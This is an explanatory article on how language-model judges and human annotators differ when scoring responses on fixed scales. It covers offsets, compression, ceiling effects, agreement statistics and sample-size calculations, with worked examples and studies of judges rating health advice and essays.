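# How language-model judges and human annotators differ when rating quality on a fixed scale

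## What does it mean to rate quality on a fixed scale?

Developers of language models need to know how good their models' answers are. A program can check a sum, but a summary or a piece of advice has no single right form, so people have usually graded such answers. People are slow and expensive, and since 2023 developers have handed much of the grading to other language models. A judge model is a language model prompted to evaluate a response, usually one from another model. It often returns a number on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 5, which may not mean the same thing as that number from a person.

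Suppose someone asks a chatbot why bread dough has to rest. Three annotators, people who grade answers, score the reply using a rubric, a set of written criteria for each score. On this rubric, a wrong answer gets 1, a correct but incomplete one gets 3, and a correct, complete and clear one gets 5. The annotators give 3, 4 and 4, and a judge model using the same rubric gives 5. Researchers compare the judge's score with a human reference, usually the annotators' average. Here the average is 3.67, so the judge's score is 1.33 points higher. The judge might tend to score high, or it might have done so only on this answer, and the annotators also disagreed with each other. Researchers need to compare scores over many responses to identify a tendency.

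Some rubrics define the quality being rated without describing every score. *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023) had models score the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5. The prompt explained what coherence meant and gave 1 as the lowest score and 5 as the highest, but it didn't separately describe a 2, a 3 or a 4. Two raters could agree on what coherence means and still disagree about what a 3 is.

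### Scores and comparisons

An absolute rating scores one response on its own. The main alternative is pairwise comparison, which means judging which of two responses to the same prompt is better. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described both methods, along with a variant that shows the judge a reference answer, meaning a correct or exemplary answer to grade against. They also described the tradeoffs. The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of systems, from 15 pairs for six systems to 4,950 for a hundred. Absolute rating needs only one score per response, but it may miss subtle differences, and its scores are likely to shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes. Scores can also be converted into pairwise verdicts by choosing the higher-scoring response, which is how reward models (models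 that output a score for use in training) are used in *JudgeBench* (2024), a test set for judges.

Developers want absolute scores because a comparison can show that one version of a model beats another without showing whether either is good. Zheng and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score several models on a 10-point scale: LLaMA-13B averaged 2.61, Vicuna-13B 6.39, GPT-3.5 7.94 and GPT-4 itself 8.99. Other developers need scores to set a cut-off. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) counted an output as valid if a judge model scored it above 9, a rule that matched human labels about 81% of the time. Scores can also serve as rewards in training, where equal scores provide no basis for preferring one response over another. Liu and colleagues warned that if a judge favors model-written text, using its scores as rewards could reinforce that preference.

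Ranking requires only that scores be in the right order, while applying a cut-off requires them to be at the right level. As *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* points out about people rating photographs, if one rater scores every face higher than another does, this hardly affects which faces are picked as the top few, but it does affect which faces are picked for scoring above a fixed value.

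### What the steps of the scale promise

A 1-to-5 scale is ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3 and a 3 is better than a 2, but the two steps aren't necessarily the same size. Vaughn and Justice (2015), in *On The Direct Maximization of Quadratic Weighted Kappa*, give the example of student essays, where the distance from 1 to 2 may not equal the distance from 4 to 5.

Averaging ratings treats the labels as quantities, but an ordinal scale only fixes their order. If system X earns two 3s and system Y earns a 1 and a 5, both average 3. If the top level is relabelled 10 instead of 5, because an excellent answer is worth far more than a good one, the order of the levels stays the same but Y's average rises to 5.5. An ordinal scale gives no basis for choosing between the two labellings. Relabelling can change averages and average differences, but it doesn't change the share of responses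 at the original level 4 or above or, with an odd number of ratings, which level is the median.

Researchers average ratings even though the points on the scale may not be equally spaced. This rarely matters when the gap between systems is large, but a conclusion drawn from a gap of a tenth of a point can depend on the assumption of equal spacing. Many-facet Rasch measurement, a family of statistical models, avoids that assumption by estimating an underlying linear measure of quality together with each rater's severity. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* describes the relation between the ordinal scores and that measure as non-linear.

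### How scores can differ from the human ones

The invented scores below are for five responses, A to E, on a 1-to-5 scale. Each judge's score for a response is an average over four runs, so it may not be a whole number.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reference | 1.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Lenient judge | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 5 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
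| Middling judge | 2.25 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| High, narrow judge | 3.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4.75 | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Capped judge | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 5 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Lumping judge | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The offset is the judge's mean score minus the human mean on the same responses. When higher scores mean better quality, a positive offset means the judge is lenient, and a negative one means it is severe. The lenient judge's only fault is its offset of +0.5. It puts the responses in the same order as the humans do, with the same gaps between scores.

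Compression is the use of a narrower range of scores than the differences in quality warrant. The middling judge has an offset of zero but halves every gap between responses. It also shows central tendency, the avoidance of both ends of the scale, raising the poor response A by 0.75 and lowering the excellent response E by 0.75. The high, narrow judge compresses just as much, but its scores cluster around 4, so it shows leniency and compression without central tendency. Central tendency always narrows the range, but a narrow range can sit anywhere on the scale. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) insisted on this distinction for human raters in *Rating the Ratings*.

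A ceiling effect occurs when scores pile up at the top of the scale, where better responses can no longer score higher. The capped judge gives both D and E a 5, although people rate them half a point apart. Its mean matches the human mean and its range is wider than the human range, so neither figure reveals the ceiling effect. A ceiling can also shrink the measured gap between two good systems. Two responses that differ in quality but get the same score form a tie. Every ceiling effect produces ties, but ties can occur anywhere on the scale. The lumping judge gives B, C and D a 3 each, though their human ratings span two points. It has no offset or ceiling effect, and its scores cover the full human range.

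Sensitivity is the ability of a set of ratings to reveal a real difference in quality, given their noise and the number of responses. Suppose two systems' true averages differ by 0.3 and individual scores have a standard deviation of 1. With 50 responses from each system, the standard error of the difference is √(2/50), or 0.2, so a gap of 0.3 could easily be due to chance. With 200 responses each, the standard error is 0.1, and a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. A judge that compresses its scores might halve both the gap and the scatter, which would leave their ratio, and therefore the sensitivity, unchanged. Compression reduces sensitivity when the noise shrinks less than the gaps, or when rounding turns small gaps into ties. A judge with the right mean and range can also be insensitive if its scores vary widely from one run to the next.

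### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement, the share of cases in which judge and human give the same answer, includes matches that come by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for these by subtracting the chance agreement from the observed agreement and dividing the result by one minus the chance agreement. The correction can be large. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculates that a judge with 85% raw agreement on MT-Bench, the question set that Zheng and colleagues built, has a kappa of only about 0.48. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) cites a medical study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. Plain kappa also suits scales poorly, because it counts a 4 against a 5 as just as wrong as a 1 against a 5. Studies of scores mostly use other statistics.

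Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. Pearson's version looks for a straight-line relation, while Spearman's and Kendall's compare only the rank order. None of them changes if a judge adds the same amount to every score or shrinks all the gaps between scores by the same proportion, so the lenient judge, the middling judge and the high, narrow judge all correlate perfectly with the human reference. James (2026) gives the same warning about annotators in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to these statistics. These differences can be large in practice. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 judge models score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The judges' correlations with human scores all fell between .47 and .56, but their average severity spanned 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. A single correlation can also mislead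 when many items have uncertain human labels. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a judge can then seem to match the human majority as well as people match each other, but fall well short of that standard on the items where people agree.

Quadratically weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. It weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a miss of two points costs four times as much as a miss of one, and then compares the total with what chance would produce. The algebra of Vaughn and Justice allows it to be written without any table of counts:

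$$\kappa_w = \frac{2\,s_{hj}}{s_h^2 + s_j^2 + (\bar h - \bar j)^2}$$

Here $s_{hj}$ is the covariance of human and judge scores, $s_h^2$ and $s_j^2$ are their variances, and $\bar h$ and $\bar j$ their means. Both faults lower the statistic. An offset enlarges the denominator, while a narrow range of judge scores shrinks the covariance in the numerator but leaves the human variance in the denominator unchanged. The formula gives 0.91 for the lenient judge, 0.80 for the middling one and 0.50 for the high, narrow one, but it can't distinguish the two faults. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026) lists two other problems with the statistic, its dependence on the distribution of scores and a fixed squared penalty that may have nothing to do with the rubric. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), where human and model scores both clustered near their own means, added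 the share of scores within one point of each other as a check.

The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance in scores that comes from differences between the responses, rather than from differences between raters or noise. Its consistency version ignores a constant gap between raters, while its absolute-agreement version counts that gap as error. The lenient judge gets 1.00 for consistency and 0.93 for absolute agreement. The high, narrow judge gets 0.80 and 0.55, because its narrow range lowers both values and its offset lowers only absolute agreement. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) treats a consistency value above the absolute-agreement value as a sign of systematic bias.

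Two raters can have a high reliability coefficient even when one scores higher than the other on average. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two specialists reached an absolute-agreement value of 0.84 over 20 ratings, although one scored 0.40 points higher on average. The coefficient also depends on which responses are in the sample. The same judge looks more reliable on a mixture of awful and excellent answers than on uniformly decent ones, because the mixture varies more in quality. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) criticizes a published rule for this reason, since the rule treats a low reliability figure as proof that the judge is incapable.

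Mean absolute error is the average difference between the judge's scores and the human's, ignoring sign. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, divide it by the length of the scale so that results on different scales can be compared. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, reports it because a uniformly strict judge can correlate well with human graders even if its scores are far below theirs. But the lenient and the middling judge both have an error of exactly 0.5, for opposite reasons. The lumping judge has the lowest error in the table, 0.4, even though it can't separate B from D at all.

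To tell which fault a judge has, a reader therefore also needs the signed offset and the spread of each set of scores. Some recent studies report the signed offset alongside the coefficients, including *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark with three annotators and three judge models, and *Vision-Language Models for Criterion-Level Grading of Handwritten Examinations in Outcome-Based Education* (2026).

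### From human raters to judge models

Almost none of these faults is new. Robert Owen, who founded the New Harmony colony in 1825, used rating scales to measure children's abilities, and Saal and colleagues trace the long history of complaints about raters. In 1920 Thorndike described halo, the tendency to let a general impression of a person influence the ratings of separate qualities. Two years later Kingsbury added raters who rate too high or too low, and what he called "fear of making distinctions". Kneeland introduced the word "lenient" in 1929, and Ford added "severe" in 1931.

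By the late 1970s, researchers were using the same words for different things. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles and found that some defined leniency as scoring above what the work deserves, and others as scoring above the midpoint of the scale. The midpoint definition only makes sense if average work belongs at the midpoint, and a high mean may simply mean that the people being rated were good. The choice of index could even reverse a result. When police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form, one form looked less prone to leniency when judged by mean scores, and the other when judged by skew. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, later catalogued rater effects, including randomness and leniency towards some groups only. Eckes (2005) describes such effects as systematic variance that comes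 from the raters and not from the people they rate.

Judge models emerged in 2023 from research on automatic text evaluation, which usually tested a measure by its correlation with human scores. That March, *Is ChatGPT a Good NLG Evaluator?* (2023) reported high correlations in most cases across five datasets. Using GPT-4 as the judge, Liu and colleagues reached an average rank correlation of 0.514 with human ratings of summaries, well above earlier automatic measures. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with 58 human graders, mostly graduate students, on 80 two-turn questions. On the first turn, excluding ties, GPT-4's pairwise verdicts agreed with people 85% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. When the researchers derived verdicts from GPT-4's scores for individual answers, agreement with people was also 85%. Counting ties lowered that figure to 60%, compared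 with 66% for the direct comparisons.

Language-model judges soon drew some of the same complaints as human raters. Liu and colleagues found that on some tasks one score dominated, such as 3 on a 1-to-5 scale. They also found that the models usually gave whole numbers even when the prompt asked for decimals, so many summaries of different quality received the same score.

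## How can a high average hide a difference in quality?

Suppose a judge model rates the answers of two systems on a 1-to-5 scale, and system A averages 4.75 while system B averages 4.40. Both systems look excellent and similar in quality. But human annotators might have given the same answers averages of 4.15 and 3.60, rating 45% of B's answers 3 or below but only 20% of A's. The judge's high averages would make that difference look smaller than it is. Whether they would also make it harder to detect depends on how the judge turns quality into a score.

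### From quality to score

Let $q$ be the quality of a response on the human scale, and $\bar q$ the average quality of all the responses rated. Before any rounding, the judge's score is

$$j^* = \bar q + \delta + b\,(q - \bar q) + e$$

Here $\delta$ is the offset. The slope $b$ is how many points the judge's score rises when quality rises by one point. The noise $e$ averages zero and varies from response to response. The judge then rounds $j^*$ to the nearest whole number, giving a 5 to anything above 5 and a 1 to anything below 1.

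Leave the rounding and the ends of the scale aside for a moment. The offset raises both systems' averages by the same amount, so it drops out when one is subtracted from the other:

$$\bar j_A - \bar j_B = b\,(\bar q_A - \bar q_B)$$

With a slope of 1, an offset of any size doesn't change the gap. A slope of 0.5 halves the gap even without an offset, as the middling judge in the earlier table shows. Slopes can also exceed 1. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked versions of code much as one human rater did, but the gap in its scores was 2.8 times as large.

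If a judge adds one point to the human rating but can't go above 5, responses that humans rate 4 and 5 both get a 5. This ceiling erases the difference between them, though responses that humans rate 2 and 3 still get different scores.

*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a more general version of the rounding step. The judge forms a noisy impression of a response's quality and gives the score for the band in which that impression falls. The probability of a score of $k$ or higher is

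$$P(\text{score} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp[-\alpha(q - \beta_k)]}$$

where $\beta_k$ is the cut point for score $k$ and a larger $\alpha$ means less noise. The bands needn't be equally wide. A lenient judge is one with low cut points, and a ceiling effect appears when the cut point for the top score lies below the quality of most of the responses.

### The standardised gap

A gap of 0.35 points means little until it is set against the scatter of the scores. The standardised gap is the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation of scores within a system:

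$$d = \frac{\bar j_A - \bar j_B}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{s_A^2 + s_B^2}{2}}$$

With $n$ responses from each system, the standard error of the difference is $s\sqrt{2/n}$, so the gap is $d\sqrt{n/2}$ standard errors wide. The raw gap affects this only through $d$. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the 5% significance level, a developer needs about $15.7/d^2$ responses per system, which is 63 if $d$ is 0.5 and 251 if $d$ is 0.25. These figures assume separate samples. When both systems answer the same prompts, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends comparing them prompt by prompt because this cancels the noise they share.

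Some studies report a gap in both scale points and standard deviations. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), an audit of demographic bias in model decisions, found a rating advantage of 0.047 points, or 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting an effect that small with separate samples would take nearly 10,000 ratings per group. The audit also reported the smallest effect it could have detected, because a null result is hard to interpret without that figure.

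The model gives the judge's standardised gap in terms of the human one. If quality has variance $\sigma^2$ within each system and the judge's noise has variance $\sigma_e^2$, then

$$d_{\text{judge}} = \frac{d_{\text{human}}}{\sqrt{1 + \sigma_e^2 / (b^2\sigma^2)}}$$

The number of responses needed is multiplied by the factor under the square root, $1 + \sigma_e^2/(b^2\sigma^2)$. For a given spread of quality, this factor depends only on the ratio of noise to slope, $\sigma_e/b$, so compression alone, before rounding, doesn't reduce sensitivity.

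A judge's reliability coefficient measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank responses, and it falls when the responses are similar. In a simulation, *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* held the judge's error rate at 4.72% and varied only how much the responses differed. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. But similar responses also make the standardised gap between two systems larger for a given difference in averages, because the scores vary less. A low coefficient on uniformly good answers is therefore poor evidence that a judge can't tell two systems apart.

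### Three worked cases

Suppose people give system A's responses levels 2, 3, 4 and 5 in shares of 5%, 15%, 40% and 40%, and system B's in shares of 15%, 30%, 35% and 20%. Two better systems, C and D, get only fours and fives, with 60% fives for C and 30% for D. For simplicity, we treat these ratings as the true quality. The "plus-one judge" adds a point to every rating, up to a maximum of 5. The "flat, noisy judge" has no offset, a slope of 0.4, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.5.

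| Rater and systems | First average | Second average | Gap | Standard deviation | Standardised gap | Responses needed per system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, A and B | 4.15 | 3.60 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.60 | 43 |
| Plus-one judge, A and B | 4.75 | 4.40 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 53 |
| Flat, noisy judge, A and B | 3.99 | 3.77 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 124 |
| People, C and D | 4.60 | 4.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.63 | 39 |
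| Plus-one judge, C and D | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 | 0 | undefined | no number is enough |

Without the cap, the plus-one judge would give A and B averages of 5.15 and 4.60, keeping the full gap of 0.55. The cap lowers the score of every response that people rated 5 by one point. This affects 40% of A's responses and 20% of B's, so the gap shrinks by 0.20, or more than a third. But the cap also reduces the scatter by almost a third, so the standardised gap falls only from 0.60 to 0.54, and a developer needs 53 responses per system instead of 43 to detect the difference. A and B differ mostly in how many mediocre answers they give, and this judge still gives those lower scores.

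C and D have no mediocre answers. They differ only in how many of their responses are excellent rather than merely good, and the plus-one judge gives both kinds a 5. People could detect the difference with about 40 responses per system, but the judge would miss it even with a million. The standardised gap on human ratings is slightly larger between C and D than between A and B, so the judge misses the difference because of where it lies on the scale, not because it is small. The same judge can therefore work well enough on last year's systems and become useless once the systems improve.

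A high average can also occur alongside a wide gap between the ratings of right and wrong answers. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), judges rated answers that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. Right answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32. When the judges also saw the correct answer, the average for right answers rose to 4.90, close to the maximum, and the average for wrong ones fell to 1.60. The gap more than doubled, from 1.59 points to 3.30.

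The flat, noisy judge is the worst at telling A and B apart, although its averages look the most ordinary and its offset is zero. Its slope cuts the gap from 0.55 to 0.22 and the scatter in quality by the same proportion, but noise then adds more scatter. The added noise multiplies the number of responses needed by $1 + 0.25/(0.16 \times 0.834)$, or about 2.9. Rounding to whole numbers adds a variance of about 1/12, which raises the factor to 3.5 and the requirement to about 150 responses.

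Averaging several runs would help this judge if the noise is independent from run to run. Four runs would reduce the factor from 2.9 to about 1.5, before rounding. Averaging won't help if the judge has the same bias on every run, such as one against a particular essay's style. Sunkavalli had each judge score every essay at least three times and found that averaging the runs made scores more stable but not more accurate.

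### How narrow a range is too narrow?

Rounding also limits which individual responses a judge can tell apart. In *A Multi-Task Evaluation of LLMs' Processing of Academic Text Input*, Li, Qin and Sheng (2025) had Google's Gemini Pro rate 246 articles from three leading information-systems journals on a scale of 1 to 10. The scores averaged 8.3, with a standard deviation of 0.50 and a minimum of 6.0. They then worked out when scores this close together can still distinguish two articles.

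Suppose the true scores can fall anywhere from 1 to 10, but the judge squeezes them evenly into a range from $H_l$ to $H_h$. The slope is then $(H_h - H_l)/9$. If the judge reports scores in steps of 0.1, two articles are sure to get different scores when their squeezed scores differ by at least 0.1. Their true scores, $w$, must therefore differ by

$$\Delta w \ge \frac{0.9}{H_h - H_l}$$

A judge that scores to one decimal place and uses the full range can separate articles that differ in quality by 0.1 points. If its scores span only three points, the articles must differ by 0.3 points, and if they span one point, by 0.9. With whole-number scores, these differences must be ten times larger, so a judge whose scores span three points is certain to separate two articles only if they differ by at least three points. Closer articles can still get different scores if a rounding boundary falls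 between them.

Nobody observes $H_l$ and $H_h$. The lowest and highest scores in a sample depend on the articles in it as well as on the judge. So the researchers assumed that the true scores had an average between 8 and 9 and a minimum between 5 and 7, since all the articles had passed peer review at top journals. The required difference is then 0.1 times the true distance between average and minimum, divided by the observed distance of 2.3. Even the most demanding of the assumed values, an average of 9 and a minimum of 5, require a difference of only 0.17 points. The paper concludes that this kind of scoring is prone to poor discrimination, but these numbers only weakly support that, because fair scores for 246 good articles would also bunch together.

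The condition also leaves out noise, which can make rounding less harmful when a developer compares averages. If two systems' unrounded scores would always be 4.1 and 4.3, a noise-free judge that rounds to whole numbers gives both a 4 every time. With noise that has a standard deviation of 0.5, the judge sometimes gives a 3 or a 5, and it gives the better system a 5 more often. Over many responses, the averages settle close to 4.1 and 4.3, so the developer can see the difference. Noise helps much less at a ceiling, because most of the scores pushed above 5 are still recorded as 5.

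### Offsets that differ between systems

An offset cancels only if the judge applies the same one to both systems. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) does the calculation for the shortest possible scale, pass or fail. Its example judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. The true difference in pass rates is multiplied by 0.90 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.85, so a 10-point difference shows up as 8.5 points. This shrinkage is equivalent to a slope below one and does little harm.

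Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers from either system but rejects 95% of A's bad answers and only 85% of B's, perhaps because B writes with more confidence. If half of each system's answers are good, A passes 47.5% of the time and B 52.5%. B's five-point lead comes entirely from the judge's errors, and collecting more responses only makes it look more certain.

In Arawjo's simulations, ordinary significance tests on raw judge scores produced too many false positives, and for many measures of agreement the risk was highest when judge and humans agreed almost perfectly. This is probably because when a judge's scores have very little noise, even a tiny remaining bias becomes statistically significant. High agreement with people is the usual justification for running such tests, so this is a problem for a good deal of published work.

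*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) separates a judge's preference for a particular system from the noise that varies between prompts. Adding prompts averages out the noise but not the preference, which only more judges can average out. The paper puts the smallest difference between two systems' scores that a benchmark can reliably detect at about $1.96\sqrt{2\sigma_\delta^2}$, where $\sigma_\delta^2$ is the error variance of a system's average. If judges' preferences have a standard deviation of 0.1 points, a benchmark with one judge can't reliably detect a difference below 0.28 points, however many prompts it uses. With four judges, the limit falls to 0.14 points.

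### Treating ordered labels as quantities

The discussion so far has treated the scores as evenly spaced, which they may not be. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (Katoch, Selby and colleagues, 2026) cites Liddell and Kruschke (2018), the usual reference on this problem, for the point that treating ordinal scores as interval data can reverse the apparent direction of an effect, and that more data won't fix this.

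A system can produce better answers on average and still receive a lower average score. Suppose the quality of system E's answers follows a bell curve with an average of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 2, while system F's has an average of 4.8 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The judge makes no errors. It gives a 5 to anything above 4.5, a 4 to anything from 3.5 to 4.5, and so on down to 1. E's scores then average 4.23 and F's average 4.72, because E's best answers can't score above 5, while its worst answers still pull its average down. The standardised gap is about 0.57 in F's favour, so fewer than 50 responses per system would usually be enough to produce a statistically significant result in favour of the worse system.

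An ordinal model estimates the cut points and the underlying quality from how often each score occurs. Katoch and colleagues use one whose cut points needn't be equally spaced. In this example the model would also have to let E and F differ in spread, because a model that assumes equal spreads would again put F ahead. A developer might still prefer F for its consistency if a terrible answer does more harm than a superb one does good, in which case average quality is the wrong basis for comparison.

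### Differences that come from the ends of the scale

Researchers often want to know whether a change helps one group more than another, a difference statisticians call an interaction. Suppose a new version of a system improves every answer by one level on the human scale. Its answers to hard questions go from 2 to 3, and its answers to easy ones go from 4 to 5. The plus-one judge scores the hard answers 3 and then 4, and the easy answers 5 both times. A developer would wrongly conclude from the judge's scores that the new version helps only on hard questions. The easy answers improved just as much, but the judge had already given the old ones the top score.

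The cap on scores can also look like favoritism. The plus-one judge applied the same rule to every response, but it raised A's average by 0.60 and B's by 0.80 because more of A's answers were already at the top of the scale and couldn't go higher. If B came from the same company as the judge, someone would probably report this difference as a preference for the company's own models.

The problem is well known in economics and political science, where researchers compare the change in one group with the change in another. Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordinal outcomes isn't well defined, so it is hard to justify the usual assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in parallel. Yamauchi's example was the effect of mass shootings on attitudes to gun control. Hole and Ratcliffe (2025), in *Difference-in-differences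 with ordinal data*, offer another method for such comparisons.

*CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage users to treat them as companions, ran its tests with two judges. Each test subtracted the score for control conversations from the score for treatment conversations. The judges ranked the chatbots almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but one judge rarely gave a 0, the lowest possible score. Its control conversations averaged 1.207, compared with 0.289 for the other judge, so there was less room for the treatment to raise the score. In one group of 24 tests, 22 were significant with the other judge and only 12 with the judge that avoided zeros. The effects even turned negative for the Claude models, whose control scores had been the lowest.

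Lack of room at the bottom of the scale explains why effects shrank, but it can't fully explain the negative ones. To produce those, the judge must have scored some control conversations above the treatment conversations. The researchers suspect that it applied a clause in the rubric more broadly than they intended, and they treat the ranking of the chatbots, rather than the sizes of the effects, as their main finding.

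Researchers can use a Tobit model to check whether the ends of the scale are hiding a difference. The model treats a top score as "at least this much" and estimates what the effect would have been on a scale with no limits. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of whether personalized AI-written scenarios change people's views on policy risks, applied it to survey answers. In one experiment, the scenarios increased the share of people at the maximum by 7.0 to 11.2 percentage points on all seven questions, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. In another experiment, the effects were smaller, and the model gave no sign that a ceiling was the cause. The method relies on assumptions about the shape of the hidden distribution and needs some scores below the maximum, so it could not help compare systems C and D.

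Sometimes a ceiling effect can't explain the whole change in ratings. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examined how earlier scores affect a judge's ratings and found that the ratings moved down. They fell more near the top of the scale, as expected from a ceiling effect, but ratings that started away from the ceiling also fell, by 0.227 points on average.

### Regression to the mean

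Even a perfect judge would appear to avoid the ends of the scale under a common test for compression. The test sorts responses by their human score and checks whether the judge scores the worst group higher than the humans did and the best group lower.

The reason is that human scores contain luck. A response that an annotator rated 5 is probably good, but it is also more likely than average to have caught the annotator in a generous mood. Write the human score as $h = q + u$, where $u$ is the annotator's error. The reliability $r$ is the share of the variance in $h$ that comes from real differences in quality. If quality and error both follow bell curves, the average quality of responses with human score $h$ is

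$$E[q \mid h] = \bar q + r\,(h - \bar q)$$

Suppose the average rating is 3 and a single annotator has a reliability of 0.6. Responses the annotator rated 5 have a true average quality of 4.2, and those rated 1 have a true average of 1.8. A judge that measures quality perfectly gives the same averages, but an analyst who ignores the annotator's errors would report that the judge is severe on excellent work and lenient on poor work, with a slope of 0.6. Averaging three annotators with independent errors raises the reliability to 0.82. The perfect judge's averages for responses with a mean rating of 5 or 1 are then 4.6 and 1.4, so the false compression is smaller but still present.

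The simplest safeguard is a second annotator. Researchers can group the responses by the first annotator's score and compare the judge's average in each group with the second annotator's. An equally reliable second annotator will also average 4.2 on responses that the first rated 5. If the judge averages 4.2 as well, there is no compression to explain. An average of 3.6 would mean that the judge is compressing its scores, or is at least harsher on those responses than a person would be. Researchers can also group the responses by the judge's score. With a perfect judge, the human average in each group would match that score.

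In Sunkavalli's essay study, which used a 1,000-point scale, the judges scored the weakest fifth of essays an average of 62 points above the human score and the strongest fifth 216 points below it. Part of this pattern is due to severity, since a judge that only pulled scores toward the middle would miss by similar amounts in both directions. Regression to the mean explains part of the rest, since the compression was weaker but still present under a check for it. The corpus of Brazilian essays has only one human score per essay, so the study can't show how much of the pattern a careful second annotator would also have produced.

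## Do judge models rate more generously than people?

Judge models sometimes rate more generously than people, but they can just as easily be harsher. In recent studies, judge models gave higher scores than experts did to the same health advice, and much lower scores than trained graders did to student essays. The same judge can also be lenient on one set of responses and severe on another, so an offset measured on one task does not reliably predict the offset on another.

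### Health advice and clinical text

In *LLM-as-a-judge for infection prevention and control and antimicrobial resistance impact*, Di Pumpo, Villani and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate 101 chatbot-written messages about antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Three experts had rated the same messages for an earlier study. Experts and judges scored each message from 1 to 5 on the same five criteria: reliability, quality of information, contribution to tackling resistance, persuasiveness and an overall rating. Total scores could therefore range from 5 to 25. The means below are calculated from the published counts of each score.

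| Rater | Median total | Scores of 1 or 2 | Scores of 3 | Scores of 4 | Scores of 5 | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 16 | 25.5% | 38.0% | 33.1% | 3.4% | 3.03 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18 | 3.2% | 38.8% | 49.7% | 8.3% | 3.63 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 | 10.7% | 26.5% | 40.6% | 22.2% | 3.74 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 19 | 12.3% | 26.7% | 46.3% | 14.7% | 3.62 |

All three judges scored higher than the experts, by about 0.6 to 0.7 points per score. Claude did so mainly by giving few low scores, while Gemini also gave far more 5s than the experts did. ChatGPT had the highest median total but the lowest mean, so which judge was most lenient depends on whether you use the median or the mean.

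The leniency varied by criterion. All three judges rated the messages' contribution to tackling resistance far higher than the experts did. But on quality of information, Claude and Gemini were less likely than the experts to give a high score, and ChatGPT didn't differ significantly from the experts. Di Pumpo and colleagues suggest that Claude and Gemini may have penalized missing citations or a lack of discussion of uncertainty. They attribute the general leniency to training on human preferences, which can reward a model for being agreeable. They didn't test that explanation, and it doesn't account for Claude and Gemini being stricter than the experts on quality of information.

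A smaller study shows how much an offset can depend on the choice of expert. Barbaric, Benseler and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based decision aid for collaborative decision-making in juvenile idiopathic arthritis*, tested a tool that recommends treatments for childhood arthritis. Three rheumatologists and a GPT-5 judge scored its output for ten cases, with 1 meaning unacceptable, 2 acceptable and 3 excellent. The judge's averages were higher than the doctors' on all four criteria:

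| Criterion | Range of the three doctors' averages | Doctors' overall average | Judge's average | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2.1 to 2.8 | 2.3 | 2.5 | +0.2 |
| Factual consistency | 1.6 to 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.8 | +0.1 |
| Appropriateness of treatment | 1.6 to 2.0 | 1.8 | 2.3 | +0.5 |
| Acknowledging the patient's preferences | 2.1 to 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 | +0.4 |

On safety and factual consistency, the judge's average fell within the range of the doctors' averages. Compared with the third rheumatologist alone, the judge would have looked severe on safety. On the other two criteria it gave higher scores than every doctor, which is better evidence of leniency, though it comes from only ten cases. The judge also gave some outputs the lowest safety score because they left out details of dosing and monitoring, while all three doctors scored them higher. Barbaric and colleagues concluded that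 the judge followed guidelines more strictly than the doctors, who also drew on experience.

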